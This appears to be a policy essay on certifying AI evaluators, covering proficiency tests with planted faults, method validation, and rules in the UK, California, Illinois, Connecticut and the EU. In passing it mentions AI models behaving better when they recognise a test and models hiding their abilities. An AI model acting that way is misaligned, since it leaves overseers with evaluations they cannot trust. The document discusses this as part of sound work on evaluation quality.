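In a proficiency test, an organiser who knows the right answer gives people a realistic task and marks their work. Forensic laboratories use such tests to check how well their staff analyse evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want similar tests for experienced AI evaluators, who would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply its methods, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. An accredited body would run the tests in line with ISO/IEC 17043.

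Where possible, examiners would also hide some of the tests in evaluators' routine work, to check how carefully they work when they can't tell tests from real cases. Evaluators may take more care when they know an examiner is watching, just as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Hiding a test would be harder in AI evaluation than in a forensic laboratory that handles many short cases. An evaluation firm may have only a few large contracts at a time, and its staff would probably notice an invented client. The organiser could instead alter part of a real evaluation, for example by replacing 20 of the 400 transcripts with copies in which the claims database failed, and see whether anyone reports the failures. The client would have to agree, and somebody outside the team would need to restore the originals before the report went out.

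Kalkar and colleagues also suggest modelling a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential on the AIGP. This fits poorly with their case for proficiency tests, since the AIGP has no practical part. The AIGP could be a model for administering and renewing the credential, but the exam would need to be very different.

### Three planted faults and a misleading result

Suppose four candidates each receive the insurance agent, its 400 test cases and the logs. The reported score is 82%, and they must say whether the agent is at least as accurate as the insurer's staff, who get 79% right. The examiners have planted three faults:

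- The files for 14 policies still contain the letters announcing the outcome. The agent gets all 140 of these appeals right.
- The harness cuts off the last page of two policies. The agent gets eight of these 20 appeals right.
- The answer key for one policy uses an old version of the wording. It marks all ten of the agent's decisions wrong, although they are correct.

They have also included a misleading result. When testers change only the customer's name, the agent reverses its decision in 12% of appeals, which looks like discrimination. But elsewhere in the logs are appeals that testers reran unchanged, and the agent reverses its decision in 12% of those too.

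Each candidate leaves out the cases they believe are faulty and recalculates the score. The intervals again assume a within-policy correlation of 0.3.

| Candidate | Faults found | False alarms | Recalculated score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three | None | 78% (68% to 89%) | The test can't show whether the agent matches the staff; repair it and run it again |
| B | All three | Discrimination | 78% (68% to 89%) | The agent discriminates, so the insurer should reject it |
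| C | Missing page, wrong key | None | 86% (80% to 93%) | The agent is better than the staff |
| D | Outcome letters, missing page | None | 75% (64% to 86%) | The test can't show whether the agent matches the staff; repair it and run it again |

An examiner who counted only the faults found would give candidates A and B the same mark. B found every fault but also accused the supplier of discrimination, when random variation explains the evidence. Without a penalty for false alarms, a candidate could also get full marks for detection by listing every fault an evaluation might have.

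C and D have the same marks for detection and false alarms, but C's mistake is much worse. C found both faults that lowered the score and missed the one that raised it, so the insurer would buy the agent because of answers the agent had copied. D missed only ten wrongly marked cases and still reached the right conclusion. Examiners should therefore mark the conclusion separately and give more weight to faults that could change the insurer's decision.

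One exercise with three faults is too short to judge an evaluator. A good evaluator with a 90% chance of finding each fault will miss at least one 27% of the time, while a mediocre one with a 50% chance will find all three one time in eight. With five such exercises and a pass mark of 12 faults out of 15, the good evaluator would pass about 94% of the time and the mediocre one about 2%, assuming that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another. Five exercises could take a week or more, which helps explain why professional bodies prefer multiple-choice exams. The number of faults should vary, and some exercises should have none, or candidates will learn to keep looking until they have found three.

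### Correct use of an invalid method

Even candidate A may be wrong about whether customers are treated fairly. Suppose the adjusters who wrote the answer key all refuse claims too readily. The score would then measure agreement with unfair adjusters, even though A removed every planted fault and calculated the interval correctly. The examiners would not take off marks, because they use the same answer key. They can only plant faults they know about, so a proficiency test can't reveal a weakness in the method that examiners and candidates share.

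This is why Kalkar and colleagues want methods to be validated separately, citing medicines and nuclear power as precedents. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance calls for data showing that an analytical procedure suits its purpose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance covers computer models that predict how a reactor will behave in an accident. Engineers check these models against experiments. For insurance agents, the comparison with an ombudsman's decisions described earlier could be used to validate the test method.

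Under their proposal, research bodies and measurement institutes would carry out such studies, and evaluators would have to justify using a method for a particular question. An oversight body would inspect the justification and the work. This would be slow, and AI systems may change before a study is complete. In the meantime, a good exam could include at least one question that no reliable method can answer, and give the marks to candidates who decline to give an opinion and explain why.

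## How governments and professional bodies recognise evaluators

Governments have started to recognise AI evaluators without waiting for an exam of this kind. Most of the new rules describe a competent evaluator only briefly and leave others to decide who qualifies.

### Routes to recognition

An insurer that wants to hire a recognised evaluator could look in a voluntary register, which lists people or firms that have agreed to a code of conduct and are removed if they break it. It could also ask for a personal certificate, such as those from the IAPP and ISACA, or choose a firm that is accredited or that a government agency has designated for the work. In each case the insurer remains free to hire somebody else. A legal requirement, by contrast, obliges a company to commission an audit and usually limits who may carry it out.

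Countries often combine these routes. In Britain, the person who signs a large company's audit must hold a recognised qualification, their firm must be on a public register, and the law requires the company to hire such a firm. Parts of this system exist for AI evaluation, but in different countries.

### Why Britain chose to certify people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that more than 520 companies sell AI assurance in Britain and that the sector employs about 12,500 people. The quality of what they sell is "currently unclear", and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues any of the existing certificates. The government considered certifying the processes firms use, accrediting the firms, and certifying or registering the people who do the work.

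Process certification would put a quality mark on a procedure, such as a bias audit or a performance test. Customers would have a clearer idea of what they were buying, and international standards would help British firms sell abroad. But certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity products, it takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also combine procedures differently for each client. The government's most serious objection is that a certificate could imply agreement on best practice where none exists and make it harder for firms to improve their methods.

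Accreditation has a similar problem, because few suitable standards exist and the firms' services vary too much for one set of requirements. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems, but these certificates don't show how well the AI performs.

Of the options it considered, the UK government thinks professionalisation has the most potential in the near term. Firms could show that they employ qualified people, and newcomers would have a clearer way into the work. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which assesses people against a common standard and recognises specialisms within it. The government suggests auditing as the first specialism for AI assurance because it is more mature than the rest of the field. It also concedes that it might be too early to set up a regulated profession.

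The objection to certifying processes partly applies to certifying people, because experts who don't agree on how to audit a system for bias will struggle to agree on what a bias auditor must know. But a certified person can learn a new method without waiting for someone to certify a new version of a procedure, and a code of ethics doesn't depend on settled technical standards. The stronger objection to certifying people is that evaluation usually takes a team, and a register of individuals can't show whether a team has the right mix of skills.

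Research by the British government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that technical auditors need deep knowledge of complex systems, while governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy. All auditors need specialist knowledge of the sector and must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or not practical enough.

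### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to prepare for the new profession. BCS leads it, and Emma McGuigan is the chair. The other founding organisations are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, complete the core group. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group.

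The consortium has an initial term of one year, so its first results are due by about the middle of 2027. BCS lists five:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that assurers need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work across borders
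- recommendations on how the profession should grow and win formal recognition

The consortium still has to choose between certification and registration. In the roadmap's terms, certification helps people develop their knowledge of a subject, while registration assesses the skills and experience they already have. An experienced evaluator without formal training might prefer registration, provided the assessors look at her work instead of counting her years in the job.

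At the launch, several members described the new profession in terms of their own. The National Physical Laboratory wants it to rest on "rigorous measurement", the Chartered Quality Institute on quality management, and the British Standards Institution on international standards. Abbott's theory of competing professions would predict this, and it isn't necessarily harmful, since evaluators need all three. But the core group includes no professional body for statisticians, psychologists or accountants, although some may be among the observers. BCS had called for registration before it took charge and would be an obvious candidate to run the register. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which has studied the arguments on both sides, is well placed to question the choice of BCS.

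Nobody knows how many people the profession will need. The government estimates that the British market could grow nearly 19-fold, from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting AI. In the same launch statement, techUK's Sue Daley says the market could grow six-fold in a decade. A training provider would plan very different numbers of courses depending on which figure it used.

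### California's designation and register

SB 813, one of two related laws that California passed on 9 September 2026, lets an AI auditor apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency designates an IVO as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for that assessment.

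The agency has until 1 January 2028 to turn this into criteria. It must consider whether an applicant can do such assessments, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. The law doesn't define "sufficient". Applicants must also set out the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will help write the criteria for their own assessors. It may also consult universities, consumer groups and trade unions.

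The law doesn't require developers to use an IVO, and the final version gives them less reason to do so than the early ones did. Under one draft, if a certified system injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The enacted law makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This protects injured people when an IVO has certified a system carelessly, but it also removes much of the commercial value of sound certification. No senator voted against the final version (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

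From 1 January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. This probably excludes a test of how often the insurance agent decides appeals correctly and a volunteer's audit of a public benchmark.

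To register, an auditor must supply a description of its services, any certificates it holds, and a standard procedure that names the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The auditor must make sure that the people on each audit "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills for it, including any specialised expertise. This fits the evidence that evaluation needs teams, but the law sets no exam or minimum qualification, and the auditor judges its own staff. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, and it may adopt further standards of competence later.

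The law also has rules on independence. For example, an auditor may not assess its own work or assign to the audit anyone who, as an employee of the client, was responsible for the audited system in the previous 12 months. Auditors must state in their reports what they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. This would show the insurer whether a favourable conclusion came from a full or partial examination.

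A licensed accountant who follows the profession's own rules automatically satisfies the law's requirements on reports, independence and the competence of the team. The accountants' code does require professional competence, so a firm that knows nothing about AI can't simply sign a report. But when the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to California's accountancy board, which may be no better than the accountant at judging whether a test harness is faulty.

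### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois went further than California by passing SB 315 in July 2026. The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, with a revenue threshold of $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

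The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. An auditor therefore needs the two kinds of expertise that Fathom found in separate communities. Auditing standards mainly cover how to plan work, gather evidence and report, and don't cover how to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities. The law also names no authority to approve auditors, as Kalkar and colleagues note, so the developer will be the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent.

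The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law. The developer must have a frontier AI framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An auditor might therefore confirm that a company followed its protocols without showing that they reduce the risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the law makes companies report serious safety incidents, which could help an auditor notice when protocols that seem sound are failing.

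Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against the state's risk standards. Using an IVO is voluntary, but a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so Connecticut kept some of the incentive that California removed. Kalkar and colleagues describe the organisations as "expert-led", a looser test of competence than Illinois's. With at most five organisations, however, officials could examine each one's work closely and learn what a more precise test should contain.

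### Pending American bills

Two US proposals would create federal licensing for AI evaluators. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed through the Department of Commerce. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the evaluation frameworks and standards. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have the Center license the IVOs itself. It would also override some state AI laws, which could disrupt auditors who have prepared for the rules in Illinois or California. Both proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk, so neither would help an insurer that wants its AI system's decisions about storm damage checked.

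An Ohio bill, HB 628, would let the state's attorney general revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, a problem that most licences ignore. An IVO could lose its licence for relying on a test like SWE-bench Verified long after the test's faults were known, even if it had broken no rule of conduct. Virginia is only studying whether IVOs would be useful.

### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives the most specific description of a qualified evaluator. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which may pose systemic risks.

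Developers that sign the code must have their own evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. As one example of a suitable background, the code gives a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk. Another is having developed an evaluation method for that risk that is widely used or was published after peer review. The third is three years of applied experience in a directly relevant field, with an allowance for fields too new for anyone to have that much.

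These are sensible signs of ability, and the word "equivalent" leaves room for the self-taught evaluators whom Apollo Research hires. But they are based on a person's career and don't test skill directly. A virologist with a doctorate may never have measured the error rate of a model used as a judge, and an evaluation method may be popular but flawed.

Developers must also bring in independent external evaluators who have significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and still can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account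 when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception allows for a shortage of evaluators, which the Illinois law doesn't appear to do. But if a developer offers poor access and low pay, qualified evaluators may not apply, and the exception would then excuse the developer from an external evaluation. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could reduce this risk by asking to see the terms they offered.

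### The texts compared

| Text | Who it recognises | Competence required | Disciplines named | Duty to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK roadmap and consortium | Individuals | Skills framework due by mid-2027 | AI, law and governance; routes in from data science, cybersecurity, software, internal audit and privacy | None |
| California SB 813 | Organisations the state designates | Expertise in assessing risks and identifying metrics; "sufficient technical expertise" | None for evaluators | None |
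| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Team collectively has the skills for the audit | Accountancy | None, but only registered auditors may do covered audits from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors that developers hire | "Demonstrated competence" | Frontier AI safety; auditing standards | Yearly for large frontier developers from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five approved organisations | "Expert-led" | None reported | None |
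| EU code, internal teams | Developers' own evaluators | Doctorate, publications, a recognised method, three years' experience or equivalent | Any field relevant to the risk | Yes, for developers that sign |
| EU code, external evaluators | Independent evaluators | Expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models | Any field relevant to the risk | Yes, for developers that sign, with two exceptions |

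The British list of disciplines is the longest, but it leaves out psychology and the other social sciences, although under the same roadmap auditors are expected to evaluate effects on society. The consortium could correct this in its skills framework. The duties in the last column all fall on the companies that develop the most advanced models, so none of them would require the insurer to have its appeals agent tested. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Organisations like these make most of the decisions that affect ordinary customers.

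### Demand before tests of competence

Laws are creating demand for AI evaluators before there is an agreed way to test the evaluators themselves. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois gave the field about a year and a half to build the expertise. California's criteria for IVOs may not appear until 1 January 2028, the day the first audits in Illinois can be due. The British framework should arrive earlier, but it is voluntary, and American developers have no obligation to follow it.

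Firms that win early audit contracts in 2028 could also cite those contracts in 2030 as proof of "demonstrated competence", even if nobody has checked their work. New York's hiring law shows the danger, because auditors started work under it while practitioners still disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Defenders of these laws can reply that demand built earlier professions. Britain first required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, when the auditor could be a shareholder with no training. Ten years later, a society in Edinburgh became the first accountants' body to receive a royal charter. Parliament dropped the audit requirement in 1856, restored it in 1900, and only in 1948 required public companies to choose auditors from recognised professional bodies. If Parliament had waited for qualified auditors before requiring audits, accountants would have had much less reason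 to organise. The American software engineers' exam had the opposite problem, with a syllabus and a licence but hardly any candidates.

The history doesn't fully support the reply. New York created the title of certified public accountant, with an exam, in 1896, decades before Congress required audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public in 1933. American accountants wrote many of their shared accounting principles after that federal mandate, though. Demand probably helps a profession grow whether it comes before or after a test of competence. But the British example shows that a country can require audits for decades without checking the auditors, and AI systems change much faster than Victorian bookkeeping did.

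The new laws may not create enough demand to support an exam. If ten developers fall under the Illinois law and each hires a team of eight, the law will create work for at most 80 auditors, about as many people as ever took the software engineers' exam. Ordinary buyers could matter more, because they can insist on a qualification without waiting for a legislature. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors are asking for evidence of assurance and that insurers are considering it when they decide what to cover.

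Regulators can screen auditors without delaying the audits. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what can already be checked, such as technical expertise, knowledge of the field and documented quality controls, and would require validated methods as researchers produce them. An oversight body would also inspect finished evaluations, including a random sample, the most consequential ones and those that drew credible complaints. An organisation whose work was seriously deficient could be denied new assignments and eventually lose its status. Inspectors can do this before any exam exists because they judge completed work. They would still need enough skill to rerun part of an evaluation, so a state that wants competent auditors will first have to hire a few skilled evaluators of its own.
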